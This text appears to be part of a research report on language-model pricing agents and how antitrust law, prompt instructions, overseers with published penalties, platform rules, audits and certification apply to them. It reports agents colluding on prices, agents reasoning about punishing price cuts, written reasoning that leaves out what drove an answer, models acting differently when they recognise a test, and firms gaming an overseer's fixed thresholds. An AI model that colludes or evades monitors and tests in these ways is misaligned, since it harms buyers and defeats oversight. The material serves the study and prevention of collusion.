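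Even that would not show whether the sellers were punishing price cuts. To find out, some sellers would have to lower selected prices on randomly chosen days and record how their rivals responded. The experiment would need enough sellers to distinguish retaliation from ordinary competition, and researchers would need to know the sellers' costs to tell whether the cuts were profitable. Petrol would be a practical market to start with because German pump prices are public and researchers can subtract a regional wholesale price to estimate each station's margin.

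## Antitrust liability when a pricing agent writes down its reasons

Cartel law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom requires some contact or understanding between competitors, so charging a high price is not in itself a cartel offence. The sellers in most of the experiments had no such contact or understanding. If two agents only watch each other's prices, their owners are probably acting lawfully, however high the prices go. Agents that message each other about prices put their owners at serious legal risk. Sellers who share a vendor's agent are at risk mainly if it draws on their confidential data. An agent's notes can help to show what its owner knew, but they can't take the place of an agreement between competitors. None of the leading court cases involved a language-model pricing agent, so these conclusions rest on analogies with employees and older software.

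### The agreement requirement in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A plaintiff must show an agreement, which courts have described as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a Third Circuit appeals ruling on hotel prices in Atlantic City, is a good recent guide to this requirement. The agreement must also restrain trade unreasonably. Under the *per se* rule, courts presume that it does when competitors fix prices or divide markets. They judge most other restraints under the *rule of reason*, weighing harms against benefits.

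Cartel members seldom leave a written agreement, so plaintiffs may rely on circumstantial evidence. Parallel prices alone do not prove an agreement, because competitors can reach the same price independently. Courts also look for "plus factors", and the Third Circuit lists three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and evidence that implies a traditional conspiracy.

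The first two kinds of evidence don't distinguish an agreement from tacit collusion. Both sellers in the logit duopoly have a motive to collude, since both earn more at the monopoly price. Staying at that price looks like conduct against a seller's interest, because a cut would raise its profit in that round. But a patient seller that expects retaliation may refuse to cut purely out of self-interest. The same court had accepted in *In re Flat Glass* (2004) that in concentrated markets these two factors may merely restate the sellers' dependence on each other. Evidence of contact between the firms therefore matters most.

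### Concerted practices in Europe and Britain

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements between businesses and "concerted practices". The EU's Court of Justice uses this term for cases where firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. One exchange of pricing plans can be enough, and the court presumes that a firm which stays in the market uses what it learned. Firms may still adapt intelligently to their rivals' behaviour, including their public prices.

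In *Eturas* (2016), the court applied these rules to software. Lithuanian travel agencies shared a booking platform that capped customer discounts at 3 percent. According to a March 2026 article on Mondaq, the court held that agencies could be liable if they were aware of the arrangement, even without an explicit agreement.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation treat a pricing algorithm as under its user's control, like an employee or a consultant under the firm's direction. A firm therefore can't escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm set its prices. Competitors may feed public data into their software, but they risk an illegal exchange if they pass sensitive data through a shared tool. The law firm Stephenson Harwood wrote in 2026 that the EU had not yet issued any infringement decisions in this area, although several investigations were under way.

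Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 has a similar prohibition. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes four situations. In the first, people agree to collude and use software to do it, which the CMA calls unambiguously illegal. In the second, competitors exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm, which can also be illegal. In the third, each firm uses an algorithm that reacts predictably to rivals, and Chapter I applies only where this amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. In the fourth, advanced AI systems learn to coordinate without anyone intending it. The post gives no view on who, if anyone, would be liable in that case.

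Even without finding an agreement, the CMA can also open a market investigation and order remedies for coordination, including the sale of parts of a business.

### Two agents that only watch prices

Suppose two shops each give a language model a profit goal and the other shop's public prices, and both end up charging 1.80. This is essentially what happened in the GPT-4 experiment. Under section 1, probably nobody is liable, because the shops have not agreed on anything with each other, and neither has agreed on anything with the other's software supplier. The answer would probably be the same if one owner had chosen a prompt because it discouraged price cuts, since the owner made that choice alone.

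Another American statute, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, prohibits unfair methods of competition and doesn't require an agreement. But in the *Ethyl* case of 1984, an appeals court held that the Commission couldn't use it against parallel pricing practices without evidence of collusion or some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose. The Commission would have a stronger case against an owner who wrote down that the prompt was meant to keep rivals from competing, but it would still be a difficult one.

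The two shops also haven't broken Article 101 or Chapter I, because they have had no contact beyond their prices. In Britain, the CMA could investigate the market and change how it works, but that wouldn't mean either shop had broken the law.

The owners can lose this protection by talking about their software. Fish and colleagues quote the law firm Winston & Strawn, which advises clients not to disclose anything publicly about their pricing algorithms, because regulators or plaintiffs could treat the disclosure as communication with competitors. A shop that announced its agent would match any price cut within the hour might only be advertising to customers, but it would also be telling its rival that undercutting would be unprofitable.

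### Two agents that message each other

Now suppose the owners let their agents email suppliers, and the agents also email each other to agree on a minimum price. The agents running the simulated vending machines did something similar when they settled on $2.15 for a bottle of water, though one charged $2.14 the same day. Between human managers, this would be ordinary price-fixing, and the undercutting would be no defence. It is unsettled whether the agents' agreement counts as their owners' agreement.

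There is a good case that a company is liable when its pricing agent agrees to fix prices. American companies are already liable when an employee violates the Sherman Act against company policy. An appeals court held this in *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), where a hotel's purchasing agent had joined a boycott of suppliers despite instructions not to. Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its terms. It would be strange if an agent could commit its owner to a purchase but not to an agreement on selling prices.

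The owners could argue that a conspiracy requires a conscious commitment and that neither of them made one, but they would probably lose this argument in a civil case. If a court accepted it, any firm could avoid section 1 by delegating its conversations to software.

Criminal charges are harder to bring against an owner who didn't know the agent was colluding. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech, Glad, then head of criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, argued that intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system". That argument covers a manager who sends an agent to coordinate with competitors, and probably one who reads the agent's messages and lets it continue. It doesn't clearly cover a shopkeeper who gave the agent an email account and never checked the account afterwards.

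European and British authorities would have less to prove, because the messages are contact between competitors. They would still have to attribute the messages to the firms. If an agent is like an employee, the firm is liable for its conduct even when the firm's managers knew nothing. For an outside contractor, the Court of Justice set a stricter test in *VM Remonts* (2016). The firm is liable if it directed or controlled the contractor, if it knew of the contractor's plan and meant to contribute, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. An owner who wrote the agent's instructions and can switch it off would struggle to deny controlling it.

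The law firm Bristows reports that in March 2026 the CMA made businesses as responsible for an AI agent's conduct as for an employee's, even when a third party supplied the agent. The statement appears to come from guidance on consumer law, which TLT's *Agentic AI* summarises in similar terms, so a cartel case could turn out differently. On competition law, Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) notes only that the CMA has warned of "agentic collusion" between businesses whose systems set prices independently. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* page records a joint statement of 30 October 2026, in which four British regulators set out how existing rules apply to personal AI agents.

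The company that developed the model is a less likely defendant. The Court of Justice held in *AC-Treuhand* (2015) that a consultancy can be liable for helping a cartel in a market where it doesn't trade. The consultancy in that case had knowingly organised the cartel's meetings, but a developer of a general-purpose model normally doesn't know what two shops' agents are writing to each other.

### Many sellers and one vendor's agent

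Most of the litigation concerns competitors that use the same pricing software. American courts picture the arrangement as a wheel, with the software company as the hub, its customers as the spokes, and an agreement among the customers as the rim. Without that agreement, there are only separate contracts between a supplier and its customers, which courts judge under the rule of reason.

| Case | Market | Result | What mattered |
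|---|---|---|---|
| *Duffy v. Yardi* | Rented homes | Claim survived, December 2024 | The judge accepted that the per se rule could apply |
| *Gibson v. Cendyn* | Las Vegas hotels | Dismissal upheld, August 2025 | The guests dropped the hub-and-spoke theory on appeal and didn't allege that the software shared hotels' data |
| *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars* | Atlantic City hotels | Claim revived, July 2026 | The guests alleged that the software combined the hotels' confidential data |
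| *United States v. RealPage* | Rented homes | Settlement approved, May 2026 | The settlement limits how the software uses confidential data |

The Atlantic City hotels allegedly sent their current prices and occupancy to Cendyn's software and charged its recommended rate about 90 percent of the time. Room rates rose while occupancy fell. The trial judge had dismissed the case partly because the hotels adopted the software over 14 years and kept the final say on prices. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) explains why the appeals court disagreed. According to the complaint, hotels were supposed to override a recommendation only in extreme circumstances, and each received a score for how often it did so. The ruling only lets the case proceed, so the guests still have to prove their allegations.

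Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* that the ruling could lead to Supreme Court review. Arnold & Porter consider the two hotel decisions largely reconcilable because the alleged facts differed. That seems right, since the judges in the Las Vegas case expressly left open how they would have ruled if the software had shared confidential data. District courts still reach different results, and an Illinois judge dismissed another claim about shared software, *Segal v. Amadeus*, in March 2026.

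The RealPage case shows that both a vendor and its customers can face claims. A judge approved RealPage's deal with the Department of Justice, Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). Under the terms, as Glad summarised them, RealPage may use only rental data at least 12 months old, can't report rents for areas smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The company admitted nothing, according to the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). Greystar, a landlord that manages over 820,000 homes, agreed to stop using software that bases recommendations on nonpublic data, Courthouse News reported. Another landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

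For a language-model agent, liability depends on where its information comes from. If a vendor feeds competitors' confidential sales figures into the agent, and each seller knows that the others' figures shape its prices, the sellers could be liable for a horizontal agreement and the vendor for running the hub. In Britain, the CMA warns that providers could be held to account for recommendations based on rivals' confidential information. An authority may also act against the vendor alone. Bristows describes a formal warning that the Danish competition authority gave in May 2026 to the vendor of an AI accounting assistant that compared its users' fees. In one example, the assistant suggested that carpenters in Copenhagen raise their prices if they charged less than the local average.

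If the sellers subscribe to the same general model and share no data, probably nobody is liable. The appeals court in the Atlantic City case distinguished the hotels' software from "identical spreadsheets or pricing formulas" for this reason. Identical prices would not change the analysis much, since Lee's Gemini sellers all opened at the same price without exchanging any data.

The case is harder if the developer trains its model on what customers type into it. Glad pointed out that most AI providers do this by default under their public terms, and argued that the model could become a hub if competing users knew about the training. But businesses can often buy a service with different terms. A customer could also know that its data may improve a model without understanding that the model will set a competitor's prices.

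The 90 percent acceptance rate would be a poor guide here because an agent that sets prices without human approval always follows its own recommendations, whether or not anyone is colluding. A court would learn more from whether the vendor discouraged the seller from changing the agent's goal or switching it off.

Two states have passed laws on shared algorithms. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and prohibits coercing others to adopt its prices. The definition covers software that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data, even public data. A popular language-model agent that reads rivals' websites could therefore qualify, although a plaintiff would still have to show conspiracy or coercion. The law also makes it easier for such claims to survive a motion to dismiss.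 New York's law applies only to rented homes but goes further. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly follows software that coordinates rents between landlords counts as having agreed with them not to compete.

### What an agent's notes can prove

A language-model agent may write more about its pricing in a day than a human manager does in a year. Glad expects such records to help prosecutors because every query to a pricing assistant leaves a log that many employees may see. His division paid its first whistleblower reward, $1 million, in January 2026.

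GPT-4 wrote notes advising against undercutting because it might start a price war. Such a note shows that the agent planned for its rival's reaction, as any sensible seller would in a market with two sellers. It doesn't show that the rival had promised anything, and the rival never saw it. An American court would most likely treat the note as evidence of motive, which every seller in such a market has. A note recording that a competitor's agent had confirmed a price floor of $2.15 would be far more damaging, because it would be evidence of contact with the competitor.

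Notes are also an incomplete record of what produced a price. The implantation trials showed that changing an agent's notes can change its prices, but some models in Tran and Yu's study wrote about retaliation and never retaliated. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints to the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned this in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Notes that never mention competitors therefore wouldn't be enough to clear a firm, and a plaintiff would need more than a note about competitors to prove a strategy.

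An expert witness could test whether the note's sentence about price wars affected the price by restoring the agent to the disputed day, removing the sentence and running the round many times. This requires the original prompt, price history, notes and model version, and developers regularly withdraw old models. Even if the sentence did affect the price, a plaintiff would still need separate evidence of an agreement.

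American courts may admit the agent's notes fairly easily. The Federal Rules of Evidence limit hearsay to statements by a person, so lawyers would probably argue mostly about whether the notes are reliable.

An agent's notes are most useful for showing what people at the firm knew. A manager who reads that the agent has agreed a price with a competitor, and leaves it running, would find it hard to claim ignorance. Firms might respond by keeping no notes or by not reading them, but Glad told his audience that “The model did it” is not compliance and only leads to the next question. His warning is about how prosecutors will judge a compliance programme, and not understanding one's software isn't itself a violation of section 1.

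A merchant might also cite an assurance from the model, such as ChatGPT's statement to Fish and colleagues that it would not lead a seller into collusion. A saved copy of such a conversation would suggest good faith but would be a weak defence. Glad noted that even a lawyer's advice is no defence to a Sherman Act charge, because prosecutors need not show that the defendant knew the conduct was a crime. In a European case about agents that exchanged messages, the conversation could even hurt the merchant by showing that the risk was foreseeable. The merchant would hardly need the assurance if the agents only watched prices.

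### Whether the law should go further

Glad argues that newer software doesn't change how the law classifies an agreement. Economic Liberties' *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* (2026) also welcomed the hotel decision as a sign that existing law can apply to pricing software. Both are convincing about firms that pool data or knowingly rely on a shared system, but they don't explain how section 1 would apply to two agents that only watch prices.

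Others worry the law already reaches too far. The International Center for Law & Economics intervened in the Atlantic City case with examples of firms that independently use the same software. The court answered that those firms don't exchange confidential data, but it declined to make the guests explain how the software worked at this early stage. A vendor could therefore face a long and expensive lawsuit over a harmless product. Customers may also accept 90 percent of recommendations just because the recommendations are good. The court cited a study by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, which found that better demand forecasts can make firms more tempted to undercut rivals when demand is strong.

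Harrington has argued that section 1 doesn't prohibit collusion by programs that learn their own pricing rules, and has proposed prohibiting some of those rules. His proposal answers an objection from 1962, when Donald Turner, later the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that courts had no workable remedy for tacit collusion because a judge can't order sellers to ignore each other's prices. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that courts could treat such pricing as an agreement, in which each seller accepts the others' invitation to charge more.

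Harrington argues that software differs from human managers because its strategy can be inspected. Courts look for communication between managers partly because they can't see what each manager would do after a price cut. With a program, they can read the code, or enter a price cut and record the response. His rule would make it illegal to use certain algorithms that support high prices through reward and punishment, whether or not the firms had agreed. To identify those algorithms, researchers would run learning programs in simulated markets and look for features that appear when prices end up high but not when they end up competitive. They would then ban those features in the simulation and check whether prices fell.

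Such a rule might cover GPT-5.2's conduct in its two cartel-like runs, where it matched price cuts in full. But firms also match prices to keep their customers, so a poorly drafted ban would outlaw ordinary competition. The rule would not cover the agents that Tran and Yu trained against a tit-for-tat partner, which kept prices high without punishing anyone. It would also be harder to apply to a language model than to a Q-learning table, because the model's response can change with its notes or a vendor update. The strongest evidence of punishment by language models still comes from those two runs, which are far too few to define an illegal algorithm.

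## Preventing collusion through instructions, audits and market rules

Cartel law probably doesn't cover two agents that only watch each other's prices, so other remedies have to change the agents or the market. Telling agents not to collude pushed prices almost down to cost in one experiment and had little effect in another. Penalties for outcomes that looked collusive worked better than written warnings in the two studies that compared them, but whoever sets the penalties must know what competitive outcomes would look like. Platforms could also reward price cuts, though the evidence comes from Q-learning programs rather than language models. Audits and certificates could catch prices that stay high even when agents don't punish price cuts, if they test outcomes as well as retaliation.

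### What a firm can tell its agent

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid tacit collusion, without explaining how. They ran each kind of pair five times in the logit duopoly, where the Nash price is 1.47.

| Pair | Price without the instruction | Price with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 2.31 | 1.04 |
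| Two myopic sellers | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| One sees the rival's past prices, one doesn't | 2.09 | 1.44 |

The instruction eliminated the high prices, but in three of the four pairs it left prices far below the competitive level. At a price of 1.04, each patient seller earns about 2 a round, compared with 24 before. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and that an authority may be unable to check whether they have.

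The instruction seems to lower prices even when no threat was sustaining them. Two patient sellers were charging 2.31, well above the monopoly price, which looks more like a mistake than a cartel. They could have kept that price on the grounds that they weren't colluding, but they dropped to the price this model charges when told to ignore the future. The instruction may therefore just have replaced one default with another.

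Garra tried a milder instruction on DeepSeek-V3.1, along with two remedies that change the market itself. Garra tested each remedy in seven 300-round runs with each of the original prefixes, P1 and P2.

| Remedy | P1 price | P1 price index | P1 runs above Nash | P2 price | P2 price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
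| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

*The last row uses the lower Nash and monopoly prices of a market with the third seller.*

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices could lead to penalties. It cut the P1 price index by more than half, but most P1 runs still ended above the Nash price. The gap between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the warning made wording matter less, because there were only seven runs of each and P1 sellers still charged 0.13 more than P2 sellers.

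Garra also reports that the warning reduced talk of price wars from 1,610 sentences to 503, but the first figure appears to come from all 42 of his original runs and the second from only 14. If so, the agents wrote about price wars roughly as often as before, with about 36 sentences per run instead of 38.

### Penalties and an extra competitor

Garra's hidden penalty takes money from sellers while prices stay high. It is based on a model by Harrington of cartels facing antitrust enforcement. In that model, a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. A seller's profit after the penalty is

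$$\tilde{\pi} = \pi - \phi X$$

where π is its ordinary profit, φ the chance of detection and X its accumulated overcharge. In each round, X keeps 90 percent of its old value and gains 15 percent of the new overcharge, which is the amount by which the seller's price exceeds the Nash price, multiplied by the units sold. The chance of detection starts at 2 percent. It rises once the market's price index has averaged more than 0.2 over 25 rounds, and also when prices jump. The program subtracts the expected penalty every round, and the agents see only their reduced profit.

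At the monopoly price, a seller overcharges by 0.45 on each of 36.5 units, or 16.5 a round. X then settles at about 24.7 and φ at 0.66, so the penalty is 16.3. This cuts the seller's profit from 33.75 to 17.4, less than the 22.29 it would earn by competing. At a price of 1.65, the penalty is about 2 and each seller keeps 26.9. A cartel that understood the formula would therefore settle near 1.65 rather than at the Nash price. The P1 agents ended even lower, at 1.51, so they may have overreacted to falling profits or never coordinated well.

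This penalty makes high prices less profitable, whatever their cause. It works only on agents that still compare prices, since one that had stopped experimenting would keep paying the penalty. The regulator also has to know the Nash and monopoly prices, which means estimating costs and demand. Errors in these estimates wouldn't necessarily do serious harm. If the regulator wrongly put the Nash price at 1.30, two sellers competing normally would each lose about 1 of their 22.3 profit per round.

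The third remedy adds a simple program as a third seller. Each round, it picks a random price between 1.43 and 1.52, close to the Nash price before it was added. Part of the resulting fall in prices is ordinary competition, because a third seller lowers the two agents' Nash price to 1.39. But every run ended below that level. The P1 agents also stopped following each other's prices, although they had kept doing so under the other two remedies.

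An extra competitor should help whether high prices come from threats or from defaults. The drawback is that someone has to stock and sell real goods. Garra also cautions that prices below the Nash level may mean sellers are under too much pressure. He treats all his results as exploratory because they come from only a few runs of one model.

### An overseer with published penalties

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a more elaborate system of penalties in the Cournot market where two firms tend to divide two products between them. They compared three regimes, with 90 runs each, using models from OpenAI, xAI and Google. The first had no rules. In the second, each firm's prompt included a constitution that prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output. In the third, an overseer enforced a *governance graph*, a published map of the states a firm can be in and the events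 that move it between them.

The graph works as follows:

1. Before the first round, the overseer publishes the positions (active, warned, fined and suspended), the permitted moves between them and the penalties.
2. Each round, a notice in both firms' prompts gives each firm's status and explains how to recover good standing.
3. The firms choose their quantities.
4. A program called the Oracle, which uses fixed thresholds and no language model, checks public market data. It looks for firms changing output in step, firms producing suspiciously similar amounts, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising.
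5. If the Oracle opens a case, a second program called the Controller moves the firm along the graph. Fines take 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.
6. Two clean rounds in a row earn a credit that lowers the fine by one level. Warnings and suspensions expire.
7. The Controller records every step in a log that can't be altered later.

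| Regime | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Average score, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50% | 71% | 3.10 |
| Written constitution | 44% | 69% | 3.02 |
| Governance graph | 6% | 24% | 1.82 |

The graph lowered the average score in all six pairings of models. The constitution made little difference overall. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast firms but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms. GPT-5 Mini had cut prices almost to cost when Keppo and colleagues told it not to collude, so a prohibition that works in one market may backfire in another.

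The reasoning behind the graph is that a penalty deters collusion if

$$pS \ge \Delta\pi$$

where p is the probability that the overseer acts, S is the cost of the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. With unit costs of 40 and 50, full market division at the monopoly price earns each firm 1,800 a round, 356 more than competing. The lowest fine would take 630 of that. Treating each round separately, the lowest fine is enough if the overseer catches the firms at least 57 percent of the time. The highest fine needs only about 20 percent.

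The firms did not always comply with the rules. The overseer took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines, because the notices to firms under review included an instruction to "diversify across commodities". The constitution also prohibited specialisation, but it did not repeat the advice each round or include a firm's own status. Repeating the experiment with the same notices but no fines would show whether the fines were necessary.

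A more serious problem is that the overseer watches the same two features that the researchers use to score collusion, concentration and specialisation, and neither measures price. Suppose the two firms kept their competitive shares of each product, 64 and 36 percent, but slowly cut total output from 73 units to 60. The price would rise from 63.33 to 70, and each firm would earn about 1,582, compared with 1,444 under competition. Neither feature would change, so the collusion score would be 0. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues warn that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds.

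The graph can also lead the overseer to punish harmless conduct, such as specialisation that lowers costs without raising prices. The overseer does not need to prove that firms are threatening each other, so it can use the graph against agents' default behaviour. But it would also fine a firm that left a market only because its rival had flooded it.

### Sending buyers to the cheaper seller

An online marketplace can influence prices without penalties because it decides which offers buyers see. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices. In their theoretical analysis, these rules can greatly benefit buyers even if sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude.

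In the logit duopoly, such a rule makes undercutting more attractive. Suppose the platform moves some buyers from the higher-priced seller to the lower-priced one whenever the higher price exceeds 1.60. The rule has no effect when both sellers charge the same price.

| Buyers moved | Best price cut from 1.92 | Profit in that round | Gain from cutting | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
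| 0 | 1.66 | 41.17 | 7.42 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 47.99 | 14.24 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 1.75 | 55.23 | 21.48 | 0.65 |

With ten buyers moved, the critical discount factor is 14.24/(14.24 + 11.46), or 0.55. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.5 could sustain the monopoly price without the rule but not with it.

Sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could still sustain collusion. A single price cut would have to gain a seller about 218 to be tempting, more than three times what both sellers together earn in a round at the monopoly price. The sellers could also get around the rule by charging 1.92 and 1.91 and swapping prices every round. Each would then get the extra buyers half the time, and the rule would cost them almost nothing.

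The 1.60 cut-off also matters because, if the platform rewarded the cheaper seller at every price, sellers would compete harder during a price war, making the threat of one more effective. If each seller earned only 10 a round in a price war, moving ten buyers would give a threshold of about 0.37, slightly lower than with no rule.

A platform can avoid these problems by taking past prices into account. For example, it could keep sending extra buyers to whichever seller cut its price first, as long as that price stayed low. A price war would then hurt that seller less. If it still earned 33.75 a round during the war, it would have no reason not to cut, however patient it was. Johnson and colleagues found in simulations with Q-learning sellers that large benefits may require rules of this kind, which depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally. Such rules stopped the programs from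 rotating demand and sharing the profits, and prices fell.

*Stackelberg POMDP* (2022) describes a stricter approach, in which a platform learns a rule for hiding expensive offers from buyers. After two Q-learning sellers post their prices, the platform sets a ceiling that depends on both prices and shows buyers only the sellers at or below it. The ceiling is hard to set because the platform doesn't know the sellers' costs. A low ceiling keeps prices down when costs are low, but if costs are higher than the ceiling, sellers can only reach buyers by selling at a loss.

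Steering may keep buyers from seeing a more expensive product that they would have preferred. Platforms also have their own interests, and in Affonso's simulation, a platform that could sell prominent placement made buyers worse off.

If agents keep prices high only by default, rivals won't retaliate against a seller that cuts its price, so even a simple steering rule could be enough to lower prices. But a seller has to try a lower price to discover the reward for it. In Lee's four-seller markets, the agents had mostly stopped responding to undercutting after about 30 rounds, so they might not notice a rule introduced later.

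### Hiding rivals' prices

A platform could also stop showing sellers each other's prices, which would make it harder to punish price cuts and to copy high prices. This would not help with an agent that sets its price from a number in its own prompt.

In experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Bichler and colleagues, hiding the rival's prices from one seller lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Sellers can still infer a lot from their own sales.

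The remedy could also slow competition among sellers with older software, because some of that software reaches competitive prices sooner when it uses the rival's price. On a public website, sellers could get around the restriction by looking at the prices shown to shoppers. If the platform hid those prices too, buyers would find it harder to compare offers.

Keppo and colleagues think their results support limits on data sharing between competitors, but warn that some data has more than one use. Rental records, for example, show both what other landlords charge and what tenants are willing to pay. The researchers also cite work in which limiting firms' access to consumer data hurt consumers. A regulator would therefore have to consider what each kind of data lets firms do.

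### Auditing past prices

A regulator could instead examine prices after the fact. Garra points to audits of pricing algorithms as a complement to penalties, citing Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024). Their approach uses pricing data to work out whether a seller could have earned more by charging other prices. Such gains should be small for a seller that competes well in each round, but a seller that keeps to a cartel price passes up profitable cuts.

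The logit formula shows what such an audit would find if it held the rival's price fixed:

| Both sellers charge | Each earns | Best price for one seller | What it would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 2.2 | 1.33 | 7.8 |
| 1.47 | 22.3 | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| 1.80 | 32.7 | 1.61 | 36.4 |
| 1.92 | 33.8 | 1.66 | 41.2 |
| 2.56 | 13.7 | 1.79 | 53.5 |

The audit would flag every price above 1.47, whether sellers feared retaliation or had just never tried a lower price, so it is well suited to catching high prices that sellers charge by default. The largest missed profit is at 2.56, the price that two GPT-5.2 sellers reached by mistake. But the audit would also flag sellers charging 1.04, which is a bargain for buyers, so a regulator would need to check whether the more profitable price was higher or lower.

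A failed audit doesn't prove collusion, since a program that is still learning also misses profits. A program can also pass when the market isn't competitive. In the market that *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* describes, the no-regret learner would gain little from charging other prices, so it could pass the audit while buyers pay far too much.

The auditor also needs to know how buyers would have responded to prices that sellers didn't charge. If both sellers have charged 1.80 every day for a year, their records contain almost no information about demand at 1.61. A regulator could require sellers to vary their prices at random occasionally, but this would cost them a little profit, and an agent might respond to a rival's random price cut as if it were deliberate.

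### Certifying agents before they set prices

Regulators could also test agents in simulated markets and certify them before firms let them set prices. In a simulation, the examiner knows the Nash price and can force a seller to cut its price, which fills the two main gaps in real market data. However, it is difficult to decide exactly what the certificate covers.

Bichler and colleagues argue that auditors must examine how a firm deploys an agent, as well as the model and the prompt, because deployment also affects the agent's prices. Their Gemini 3 Flash agents priced high or low depending on the set-up, so a certificate for the model alone would mean little. Auditors would have to test the whole program, including what data it receives, how often it calls the model and what notes it keeps, and repeat the tests when the vendor updates the model.

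Test results also depend on the choice of rival. An examiner who tested a myopic GPT-5-mini seller only against a copy of itself would miss the high prices that arise when it competes with a patient rival. Agents may also recognise that they are being tested, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research showing that models can behave differently when they do. A simulated market with two sellers and round-numbered costs would be fairly easy to recognise as a test.

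A certificate based only on how an agent responds to a forced price cut would miss high prices that don't depend on retaliation. For example, the agents that Tran and Yu trained against a tit-for-tat partner would pass a test for retaliation but fail a test of whether prices stayed near the Nash level. An examiner who wanted to protect buyers would need both tests, because an agent could also price competitively in the second test and still punish a rival that undercut it later.
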